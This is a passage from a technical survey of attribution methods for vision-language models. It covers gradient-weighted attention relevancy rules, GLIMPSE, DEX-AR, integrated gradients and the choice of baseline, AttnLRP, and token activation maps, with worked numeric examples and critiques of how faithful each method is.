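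The grounder found regions that the answers depended on. But questions in V* usually concern one small object, and hiding that object would ruin the answer no matter how it was located. A separate object detector might pass the same test without revealing anything about the model's own computation. The result also comes from a module that Zhu and colleagues trained to point at relevant regions, so we can infer little from it about the attention weights of an ordinary model.

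## Gradient-weighted attention: from the 2021 relevancy rules to generated answers

Attention weights alone don't show which tokens affected the answer, but gradients can help. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) combined the two in a set of relevancy rules. Later researchers adapted these rules to models that generate whole sentences.

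### The relevancy rules

The method starts with a single target $y$, such as the model's score for the word "red". A backward pass gives the gradient of $y$ with respect to every attention weight, which is how fast $y$ would rise if that weight rose slightly. In each layer, the method multiplies the weights by their gradients, replaces negative products with zero and averages over the $H$ heads:

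$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^h \odot A^h\right)^{+}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication of matching entries, and the plus sign means that negative values are set to zero. Suppose the attention from the word "colour" to a bus patch is 0.5 in one head, with a gradient of 2, and 0.8 in another, with a gradient of −1. The products are 1.0 and −0.8. The −0.8 is set to zero, so the average across the two heads is 0.5.

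The multiplication partly corrects for visual sinks. With $o_i$ as a head's output at token $i$ and $v_j$ as the value vector of token $j$,

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\; v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}$$

A token therefore scores low if its value vector is tiny or points in a direction that doesn't affect the target, even if the token receives a lot of attention.

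To follow information through several layers, the method keeps a relevance matrix $R$. It starts as the identity matrix, because each token initially represents only itself, and each layer updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The first term keeps the relevance from earlier layers. The second adds what each token takes from the others, including what those tokens had already taken in.

This example uses the same three tokens as the rollout example: a bus patch, the word "colour" and the final position. Suppose that in $\bar{A}$, "colour" takes 0.5 from the patch in layer 1, the final position takes 0.4 from "colour" and 0.1 from the patch in layer 2, and all other entries are zero.

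| Row of $R$ | Bus patch | "colour" | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "colour", after layer 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Final position, after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Final position, after layer 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

The patch's score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, and 0.2 of this came through the word "colour".

This indirect route is important in real models. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between groups of tokens in four LLaVA models. They found that image information moved into the question tokens in the lower and middle layers, and from there to the final position in the higher layers.

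### Models with separate image and text streams

LLaVA puts image and text tokens in one sequence, so a single matrix $R$ covers every pair of tokens and the rule above is enough. The final row of $R$ contains scores for both the patches and the words.

Some older models, such as LXMERT, process image and text in separate streams. Cross-attention layers let the tokens of one stream take information from the other. Chefer and colleagues use four matrices for these models. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ record relevance within the text and within the image, and start as identity matrices. $R^{ti}$ records the relevance of image tokens to text tokens, $R^{it}$ records the reverse, and both start at zero because the streams have not yet mixed.

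When text tokens attend to each other, they also pass on image information that they already have, so the method applies the basic rule to $R^{ti}$ as well as $R^{tt}$. When text tokens attend to the image, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}$$

The method computes $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ by rescaling the relevance gathered from other tokens so that each row sums to 1, then adding back the identity matrix. The update to $R^{ti}$ accounts for earlier mixing within each stream. The update to $R^{tt}$ accounts for text information that had moved into the image tokens and now returns to the text. Swapping $t$ and $i$ gives the rules for image tokens that attend to the text.

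The original tests used 10,000 questions about images. Chefer and colleagues removed LXMERT's input tokens, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. For image tokens, the rules scored 51.1, against 54.2 for last-layer attention and 57.2 for attention rollout. For words, the scores were 21.6, 32.6 and 39.3, in the same order. The image results are closer together partly because LXMERT could answer many questions from the text alone. It also had only 36 image regions and chose an answer instead of writing one.

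### From one output to a whole answer

Each token in a generated answer is a separate target, so the method needs one backward pass and produces one map per token. The simplest way to combine the maps is to average them, but in "The bus is red" this would give half the total weight to "The" and "is". Newer models also have many more layers, and noise from the early ones can build up. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) deals with both problems by explaining only selected output tokens and using only the last few layers.

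Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, instead keeps every layer and token but gives them different weights. Within a layer, each head's weight depends on how much attention it gives to positions with large positive gradients. The method combines the heads into a matrix $E_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, rescales its rows and updates the relevance matrix:

$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)R, \qquad \alpha_\ell \propto g_\ell\, e^{\lambda_d \ell}$$

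Here $g_\ell$ is the total size of the layer's gradients, and the exponential gives later layers more weight. With Shen's setting of $\lambda_d = 0.2$, each layer's exponential weight is about 1.22 times the previous layer's, so the last 20 layers, about 30% of the model, have 98% of the total exponential weight.

The method then combines the maps of the generated tokens. For the image map, the weight of token $t$ is

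$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave the token and $a_t$ is the average relevance of the prompt to it. If "red" has a probability of 0.90 and a prompt relevance of 0.3, and "is" has 0.98 and 0.1, their products are 0.270 and 0.098. Between these two words, "red" gets 73% of the weight.

The difference comes entirely from prompt relevance. Confidence is slightly higher for "is", because function words are often easy to predict. Shen describes an optional step that moves weight from function words to the content words they belong with, but omits this step from the final map because function words can have informative maps themselves.

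Weighting by confidence can also hide errors. In one of Shen's examples, the model described several dishes and wrongly included noodles. "Noodles" had a low probability, so its map contributed little to the combined map. Anyone investigating that mistake would need the map for "noodles" alone.

### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

Shen's main result is that GLIMPSE matches human attention better than earlier methods do. The human data come from VQA-HAT, which Das, Agrawal and colleagues collected for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016). Participants saw a blurred image with a question and its answer, and used a mouse to sharpen the regions someone else would need to answer the question. The maps show what people considered useful evidence rather than where they looked, so agreement with them measures plausibility.

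Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL-32B with open-ended questions from this dataset. Its maps had a rank correlation of 0.250 with the human maps, compared with 0.171 for the best version of the relevancy rules. Das and colleagues found a correlation of 0.623 between different people's maps and 0.458 between the human maps and a simple map that was brightest in the centre. Shen used a different selection of questions, so the two studies' numbers are only roughly comparable. But a map made without using the model or the question can clearly score well on this measure.

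A faithful map can also score badly. When asked what type of court a picture showed, the model correctly answered that it was a clay tennis court. People had sharpened the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. This difference counted as disagreement in the score, although the surface is good evidence for clay.

To test faithfulness, Shen deleted or restored the highest-ranked patches and measured the log-probability of the model's original response. The results below are for the top 30% of patches, scaled so that the blurred image scores 0 and the original image scores 1.

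| Method | Correlation with people | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Relevancy rules, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Relevancy rules, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

These results depend on how the model responds, so they are better evidence for GLIMPSE than the correlations are. The human maps still did better on both tests, even though the people who made them knew nothing about this model. GLIMPSE therefore missed some evidence that the model's answer depended on.

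The choice of layers seems to matter most. Without the preference for later layers, the correlation with people fell from 0.250 to −0.167. Using only the last 20 layers while keeping the preference gave 0.237, so the early layers added little. Removing confidence from the token weights lowered the correlation to 0.185. Shen measured these changes only by agreement with people, so the results don't show which parts of the method make it more faithful.

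Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, tested an extension of GLIMPSE on Evo-1, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. They hid the 10% of patches with the highest scores and measured how often the simulated robot completed its task:

| Benchmark | Random patches | Early-layer attention | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
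| LIBERO | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |

Lower success rates are better here. The gradient method identified patches that were more important than those identified by plain attention on Meta-World, but less important on LIBERO. Agrawal and colleagues tuned their gradient method on both benchmarks but used the attention method with its published settings, so the gradient method's loss on LIBERO is stronger evidence against it.

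### DEX-AR

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) analyzes each layer separately instead of passing relevance from one layer to the next. When the model generates a word, DEX-AR estimates the word's score at each layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's hidden state. It then computes the gradient of this score with respect to that layer's attention weights and keeps only the row for the current position.

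Each head gets a weight based on its largest gradient for any image token and its largest for any text token:

$$w = \left(\max_{j \in \text{image}} \nabla A_j - \max_{j \in \text{text}} \nabla A_j\right)^{+}$$

A head with maximum gradients of 5 for the image and 2 for the text gets a weight of 3, while a head with 4 for the image and 6 for the text gets a weight of zero. The word's map is the weighted sum of the positive image gradients over all heads and layers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

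DEX-AR weights the words in a similar way. It takes the largest image gradient and the largest text gradient across all heads and layers, then subtracts the text gradient from the image gradient. The result is the word's weight, with negative values set to zero. In one example, the model split "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlighted the suitcases, while "case" got a weight of zero because the preceding text was enough to predict it.

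To test this filter, Bousselham and colleagues built answers such as "I see a bus as well as a car" and labelled the object names as content and the other words as filler. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, their score for separating content from filler rose from 9.2 without weights to 16.8 with head weights alone, 89.3 with word weights alone and 96.1 with both. The filter clearly recognises the intended filler words. But the labels are based on grammar, and a word such as "as" can depend on the image if the model adds it only because it detects a second object.

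Their deletion test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour and measured how much harder it became for the model to predict the correct answer. They used 5,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and 1,000 questions from VQAv2, a collection of questions about images. Higher scores are better in this table:

| Model | ImageNet: best alternative | ImageNet: DEX-AR | VQAv2: best alternative | VQAv2: DEX-AR |
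|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.17 | 2.31 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BakLLaVA | 13.50 | 18.10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PaliGemma | 1.86 | 2.71 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Florence-2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

DEX-AR was much better at explaining object names in BakLLaVA and PaliGemma, but had almost no advantage on questions. It took 0.71 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 6.20 for the relevancy rules. The test used the correct answer instead of the model's own, so its results are less informative about cases where the model was wrong.

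The bigger concern is that DEX-AR uses only the direct connections from the image to the current word, so in the three-token example it would miss the path through "colour". It would also count a strong gradient on "colour" as evidence that the final word depends on text, even if "colour" had taken in information from the bus. The filter could then give little or no weight to a word that the image had determined. Bousselham and colleagues argue that the current position is the right place to measure because all the information for the next word must pass through it. That is true, but image information can also reach that position through earlier words rather than directly from image tokens.

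DEX-AR also uses the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight. A patch can therefore get a high attribution if more attention to it would raise the word's score, even when the head gave it almost no attention.

### Evidence against the answer

GLIMPSE and DEX-AR follow the relevancy rules in dropping negative values. *Grad-SAM* (2022) gives a practical reason: in the text model BERT, many attention weights close to zero had negative gradients, and together they could cancel the few large positive values. In DEX-AR, dropping negative gradients raised the overlap between the maps and the outlines of objects from 31.6% to 36.3% on LLaVA-1.5. This overlap measures plausibility, and a map with less evidence against the answer may look cleaner without being more faithful.

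Setting negative contributions to zero prevents the map from showing evidence for a competing answer. In the earlier example, one head's contribution to "colour" was 1.0 and the other's was −0.8. Keeping both would lower the average from 0.5 to 0.1 and the patch's final score from 0.3 to 0.14.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, kept the negative values when explaining an image classifier. They attached a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 other images and explained the original image's class. Results were similar with and without the negative values when they removed the highest-ranked tokens first, but keeping the negative values did better when they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first. That version ranked the zebra lowest, and the classifier's accuracy rose at first as they removed it.

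Signed maps worked poorly on images with a single object, often covering only part of it. Cui and colleagues got more useful maps by explaining the difference between two classes. For an image of a bald eagle, the map for "bald eagle" against "kite" marked the bird's white head as evidence for "kite". The researchers then found that the training images labelled "kite" included many bald eagles.

Keeping the signs also causes a problem when $R$ combines several layers, because two negative entries along a path multiply to a positive score even if the patch lowered the target.

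### What the scores leave out

Each layer of a language model also has a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately after attention has mixed the tokens. With $a_i$ as the attention output and $f_i$ as the feed-forward output, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

The relevancy update has a term for the vector that carries over and a term for attention, but none for $f_i$. The feed-forward networks still have some effect on the relevancy scores, because the gradient for each attention layer passes through all the later networks. If a later network removes information about the bus before it can affect the answer, the gradient for the earlier attention to the bus will be small. But the rules don't measure how much a feed-forward network itself contributed. *LIG* (2026) measures attention and feed-forward contributions separately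 within each layer, using integrated gradients.

The update also counts some effects twice. The gradient of a layer-1 attention weight already includes the effect of later layers on the answer, so multiplying it by the gradient-weighted attention of layer 2 counts part of that effect again. As a result, removing a patch with a score of 0.3 won't necessarily lower the target by 0.3, and the scores don't add up to the target. The scores are useful mainly for ranking tokens, and only as far as deletion and insertion tests support the ranking.

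## Integrated gradients and the choice of a blank input

A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the target, so it can be close to zero for evidence that determined the answer. Suppose a photograph shows a large red bus, and half of the bus is enough for the model to answer "red" with near certainty. Making the bus slightly fainter barely changes the target, so the gradients for its tokens are tiny, even though deleting the whole bus would change the answer. This problem, called saturation, also affects the relevancy rules, because they use gradients measured at the original input.

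Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a function of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

A function can rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stay flat after that. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although its output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients measures the gradient at every point between a baseline input and the real one.

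### Averaging along a path

For input number $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the target, $x$ is the real input and $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the real one. The score is the average gradient along this path, multiplied by the difference $x - x'$. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so $x$ scores 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

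This generalises to any number of inputs, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

It holds because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. A token's vector contains thousands of numbers, each with its own score, and the token's score is the sum of those scores.

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the features, since other paths between the same two inputs give different scores with the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under different sets of axioms.

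Averaging the gradients seems to find more useful tokens. *GrAInS* (2025) steers a model towards better answers, using attribution scores to choose which tokens to build on. In a test on a Llama language model, average accuracy was 59.8% with integrated gradients, 55.4% with plain gradients and 52.8% with randomly chosen tokens.

### What counts as blank

The baseline is a harder choice when a model has two kinds of input. Suppose the output is the image evidence $v$ times the question word $q$, so that the model needs both:

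$$F(v, q) = v\,q$$

Both are 1 in the real input. The scores depend on where they start:

| Baseline | Image score | Question score |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0, question 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Image 0, question 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Image 1, question 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Image 0.5, question 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When the image and the question both start at 0, the gradient for the image is $q$, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. When the question stays at 1, that gradient is 1 along the whole path, and the question scores zero because its value never changes. In the last row, the blank image removes only half of the evidence, as a mild blur might, which halves the image's share. All four rows satisfy completeness and describe the same model with the same input.

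The second row is usually the right choice for finding out whether a model used the image to answer a question, because it measures what the image adds when the question is already present. The first row divides credit between the image and the question for something that neither could produce alone.

Choosing a blank for each input is also difficult. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, but the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the pixels of a completely black bus would score zero. For text they use vectors of zeros, partly because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues, however, that ordinary language models never learn to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information. The model in that study learned to treat a special mask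 token this way because it was trained to fill in masked words.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose baselines by experiment for models that process scanned documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the input with each combination of candidate blanks and picked the combination that reduced performance least. They reasoned that all blanks remove information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the input looking unfamiliar. For the document model LayoutLMv3, the chosen blanks were an average image and the mask token. However, a blank might also reduce performance less because it leaves some of the information in place, as in the last row of the table.

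### One word and four pictures

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* by Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) uses integrated gradients to compare the influence of image and text. The researchers asked models to rate how concrete a word is, from 1 to 5, while showing them a picture that should not affect the rating. For abstract words, adding a matching photograph from ImageNet raised Qwen2.5-VL's typical error from 0.77 to 1.07 points. For concrete words, it lowered the error from 1.14 to 0.82.

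To see what had changed inside the model, Jiang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a single word, "nature", which people rate at 2.92. They measured the scores at the first block of the language model, using 8 steps along the path. The baseline was a black image, with padding tokens in place of the user's text. The target was the raw score of whichever token the model predicted. They then added up the absolute scores and calculated the image's share:

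$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{image}} |\mathrm{IG}_t|}{\sum_{t} |\mathrm{IG}_t|}$$

| Picture | Model's rating | Image share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 0.2% |
| Random noise | 3 | 4.5% |
| ImageNet photograph | 5 | 7.8% |
| Wikimedia photograph | 5 | 9.9% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model relied more on the image when it was a real photograph, and that this coincided with a worse rating. The change from 3 to 5 is stronger evidence than the shares. The word and the question stayed the same, so the change is direct evidence that the photographs affected the answer.

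One problem is that the target changed along with the picture. The first two rows explain the score for "3" and the last two explain the score for "5", and the model may depend on the image more for one score than for the other. Explaining the margin between "5" and "3" for all four pictures would avoid this.

The photograph's low shares also depend on the baseline. Replacing the whole question with padding removes the request for a number, so the text gets credit for the model giving a rating at all. So a share of 9.9% doesn't mean that the photograph had a tenth of the influence on which number the model chose. Keeping the question fixed and fading in only the image would come closer to measuring what the researchers wanted to know.

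### What absolute values do to the total

Taking absolute values of the scores breaks completeness, so their total no longer corresponds to a change in the output. For example, scores of 3 and −2 sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 5.

Summing absolute scores can inflate the share of whichever input has more tokens. Suppose 576 image tokens have no real effect, but each score is wrong by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. The signed scores sum to zero, while the absolute scores sum to 5.76. If the question's 12 words each score 0.48, they also sum to 5.76, so the image gets a 50% share despite having no effect. With four times as many image tokens and the same error per token, its share would be 80%.

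The random-noise picture suggests that something like this may have happened with "nature". The noise contained nothing to recognise and left the rating at 3, but its share was more than half that of the ImageNet photograph. Qwen2.5-VL also gives larger pictures more tokens, so a difference in size could affect the shares.

Signed sums have the opposite weakness. If half of a picture strongly supports "5" and the other half strongly opposes it, the signed scores cancel and the image appears irrelevant. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would show both. Saifullah and colleagues instead divide the score of each word or patch by the number of values in it, which stops large groups from scoring higher just because they are larger. Yuan and colleagues calculate the shares from Shapley values rather than gradient scores, after masking the image and the text.

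### Whether eight steps are enough

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the path, so it averages the gradients at $m$ sampled points. Completeness holds exactly for the integral, but this average only approximates it. Suppose the output rises linearly from 0 to 1 between 90% and 95% of the way along the path and is flat elsewhere. The scores should sum to 1, but if we sample eight evenly spaced points, the last one at the end, none falls within the rise and the scores sum to 0. If the rise is between 85% and 90% instead, one point falls within it, where the slope is 20, so the scores sum to 20 / 8 = 2.5.

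*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on this error. The bound depends on how quickly the gradient changes and on the square of each step's length. With steps of equal length, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to get within 5% of the correct total for most of their networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), three large language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters needed about 500 steps, and the researchers used 1,000 for Qwen2.5-7B because it converged more slowly. Qwen2.5-VL is that model's vision-language counterpart, so 8 steps were probably too few for the "nature" example.

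This isn't certain, because the number of steps needed depends on the network and the path. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) examined an image model and found that the error in the total was already below 1% at the smallest step counts, which started at 8, but the ranking of the most important paths through the network took about 64 steps to settle on most images. A correct total can therefore hide errors that cancel. A wrong total is still a clear warning, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend always comparing the sum with the actual difference in output. Jiang and colleagues state that their formula satisfies completeness but don't report this comparison in their description of the method.

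### Passing relevance backwards with AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works without a path. It starts with the output's score, called relevance, and divides it among the values that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to the attention layers of language models and vision encoders.

In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

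$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Input $i$ adds $W_{ji}x_i$ to output $j$, which has total value $z_j$ and relevance $R_j$. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to an output with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5.

Attention multiplies weights by values, so AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value. Suppose a head gives a bus patch and a sky patch a weight of 0.5 each, and their values are 4 and 2, so they add 2 and 1 to the output. If the output has a relevance of 6, the bus product receives 4, of which 2 go to its attention weight and 2 to its value. AttnLRP passes the value's share back to the bus token and the weight's share back through the softmax to the query and key that produced the weight.

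For the softmax, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Some relevance is lost at the softmax, which produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues therefore assign part of the relevance to a constant term instead of to any input. If the first output has a relevance of 1, only about 0.24 reaches the inputs when they are 2 and 0, and less than 0.001 when they are 10 and 0. Saturation therefore still affects the route through queries and keys, though not the one through values.

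In feed-forward networks, AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the activation function and applies the linear rule elsewhere. It can therefore trace evidence through these networks, for which the relevancy rules have no term. It needs only one backward pass, and Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than integrated gradients on the models where they compared the two.

AttnLRP doesn't require a blank input, but its rules still contain reference points. Giving each factor half the credit for a product is the same as starting both factors at zero, as in the first row of the earlier table. The scores can also depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different scores from an older form of LRP. *Revisiting LRP* reports that LRP methods for transformers ignore the part of the network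 that encodes each token's position, so some relevance is lost.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

Even when computed exactly, integrated gradients can't answer some of the questions people use them for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley-based SHAP. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

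The theorem has two further conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of interest. Second, the set of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour inside that range with linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

The basic idea is visible with one input, a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. Three models all give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value:

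- The first rises steadily all the way.
- The second reaches 1 at 0.8 and then stays flat.
- The third reaches 1.2 at 0.8 and is falling as it passes through 1.

Because of completeness, the input gets a score of 1 in all three models. A small increase in the input would raise the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's, but nobody could tell from the score which of these would happen.

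Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of tests. Imagine using attribution scores to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a watermark on an X-ray. The test's sensitivity is how often it is guaranteed to detect a model that does, and its specificity is how often it is guaranteed to clear a model that doesn't. For any test based only on the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

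A test with a guaranteed sensitivity of 90% can therefore guarantee a specificity of at most 10%, which is no better than a weighted coin that comes up "yes" 90% of the time. The same limit applies to deciding whether to increase or decrease an input to improve the result. Converting the scores into absolute shares doesn't help, because it adds no information.

These are worst-case guarantees, and real trained networks might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. These networks were far smaller than a vision-language model, and the tests changed individual pixels, so the results may not carry over to objects or whole patches.

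The theorem leaves several approaches open. Attribution can describe a linear model correctly, and a plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Extra knowledge about the model or its training could also rule out the misleading cases. The theorem doesn't cover AttnLRP, because its softmax rule breaks completeness, but that doesn't make AttnLRP reliable.

The most dependable alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a 10-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if its output can't change too abruptly. The worst-case number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method works best for testing a specific suspicion about a small part of the image.

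## Token activation maps: reading an image token as a word

Token activation maps start from the image tokens, unlike the methods described so far, which work backwards from the answer to the image. The maps use the model's vocabulary to read what each token encodes, then highlight the tokens that match a chosen word.

### The logit lens

A language model picks its next word by comparing the final hidden state at the current position with an output vector for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, makes the same comparison at other layers and positions. For an image token with hidden state $h_j$ and a word with output vector $u_w$, the score is

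$$a_j(w) = h_j \cdot u_w$$

If an image token's hidden state is (2, 1) and the output vectors are (3, 0) for "bus" and (0, 2) for "sky", the scores are 6 and 2, so the token matches "bus" better. The scores for one word at every image position form a heatmap. Each generated word has its own output vector, so it has its own map.

It is surprising that this works, because the model is never trained to predict words at image positions. Neo and colleagues tested it on large objects in 170 photographs. In the best layer for each image, the top word was the object's name at 23.7% of the object's positions in LLaVA-1.5, but only 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. Some positions gave words for finer details, such as the start of "diamond" on a patterned sweater.

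A low score is weak evidence that the content is missing. Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with the hidden states of words in three million captions, instead of with output vectors. Across 15 models, an AI judge could relate 68% of image tokens to the picture this way, compared with 24% using the logit lens. Low scores may come partly from a component that image tokens share with text. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches in late layers matched commas, "a" or "in", but removing the shared component made them match words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

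### Subtracting the earlier words

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the raw maps for related words often highlight the same places. In one caption, the map for "fork" also highlighted a plate mentioned earlier. The paper's method, TAM, treats this overlap as interference from earlier words and subtracts it.

The raw map $A_i$ for word $i$ contains the logit lens scores of all image tokens in the final layer, with negative scores set to zero. TAM also applies the logit lens to each earlier word $k$ in the prompt and answer. This gives a relevance $r_k$, which measures how strongly the hidden state at that word's position matches word $i$. The interference map is the weighted average of the earlier words' maps:

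$$E_i = \frac{\sum_k r_k A_k}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Earlier copies of the same word get a relevance of zero, so a repeated word doesn't cancel itself. TAM then computes

$$\bar{A}_i = \big(D(A_i - s\,E_i)\big)^{+}, \qquad s = \frac{A_i \cdot E_i}{E_i \cdot E_i}$$

The scale $s$ makes the interference map fit the raw map as closely as possible, and $D$ is a noise filter. In this example, "plate" has a relevance of 3 to "fork", and "table" has a relevance of 1:

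| Map | Fork patch | Plate patch | Tablecloth patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plate", raw | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| "table", raw | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Interference | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| "fork", raw | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| "fork", after subtraction | 8 | 0 | −2 |

The scale is 106 / 53 = 2, so TAM subtracts 2, 12 and 8. The raw map was brightest on the plate, but only the fork remains after TAM sets the −2 to zero.

The filter removes isolated bright spots. It sorts the nine values in each three-by-three window and averages them with weights that peak at the median:

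$$g_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-4)^2}{2\,(\sigma/\mu)^2}\right), \qquad i = 0, \dots, 8$$

Here $i$ is the rank, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are the window's standard deviation and mean. If the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, a single 9 among eight zeros becomes about 0.5, whereas a plain average would give 1.

### Where the overlap comes from

Earlier words in the answer can't have changed the image tokens, although Li and colleagues describe the overlap as activations that later words inherit from earlier ones. Most current models put the image before the question (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026, *Encoded but Unused*), so the causal mask prevents the image tokens from attending to the question or the answer. The raw map for "fork" would therefore be identical if the model had never written "plate". The plate's tokens probably partly match "fork" because forks and plates often appear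 together.

Subtraction can still make a map clearer, but it removes whatever two words' maps share, including real evidence. In "The bus is red", suppose the raw map for "bus" has a value of 8 on the bus and 0 on the street, and the raw map for "red" has 4 and 1. If "bus" is the only relevant earlier word, the scale is 0.5 and subtraction leaves 0 on the bus and 1 on the street, so the map for "red" highlights the wrong region.

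### Localisation results

Li and colleagues tested TAM on seven models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 families. They used three datasets with outlines of the objects: COCO Caption (5,000 images), GranDf (1,000) and OpenPSG (3,176). The object score divides the area that the highlighted region and the outline share by the area that they cover together. The function-word score is the share of the image that stays dark for words such as "the" and "and". The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. The results for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO Caption were:

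| Method | Object score | Function-word score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 5.7% | 96.5% | 10.8% |
| AttnLRP | 9.9% | 52.4% | 16.7% |
| Raw map | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
| Subtraction only | 22.4% | 69.0% | 33.8% |
| Filter only | 24.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| TAM | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |

Attention rollout has the highest function-word score because its maps are mostly dark for every word. The filter alone improved the object score more than the subtraction did, and the subtraction mainly helped with function words. TAM's combined score was higher than the raw map's in all seven models, by 5.5 to 11.0 percentage points on COCO Caption.

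### Adding context between patches

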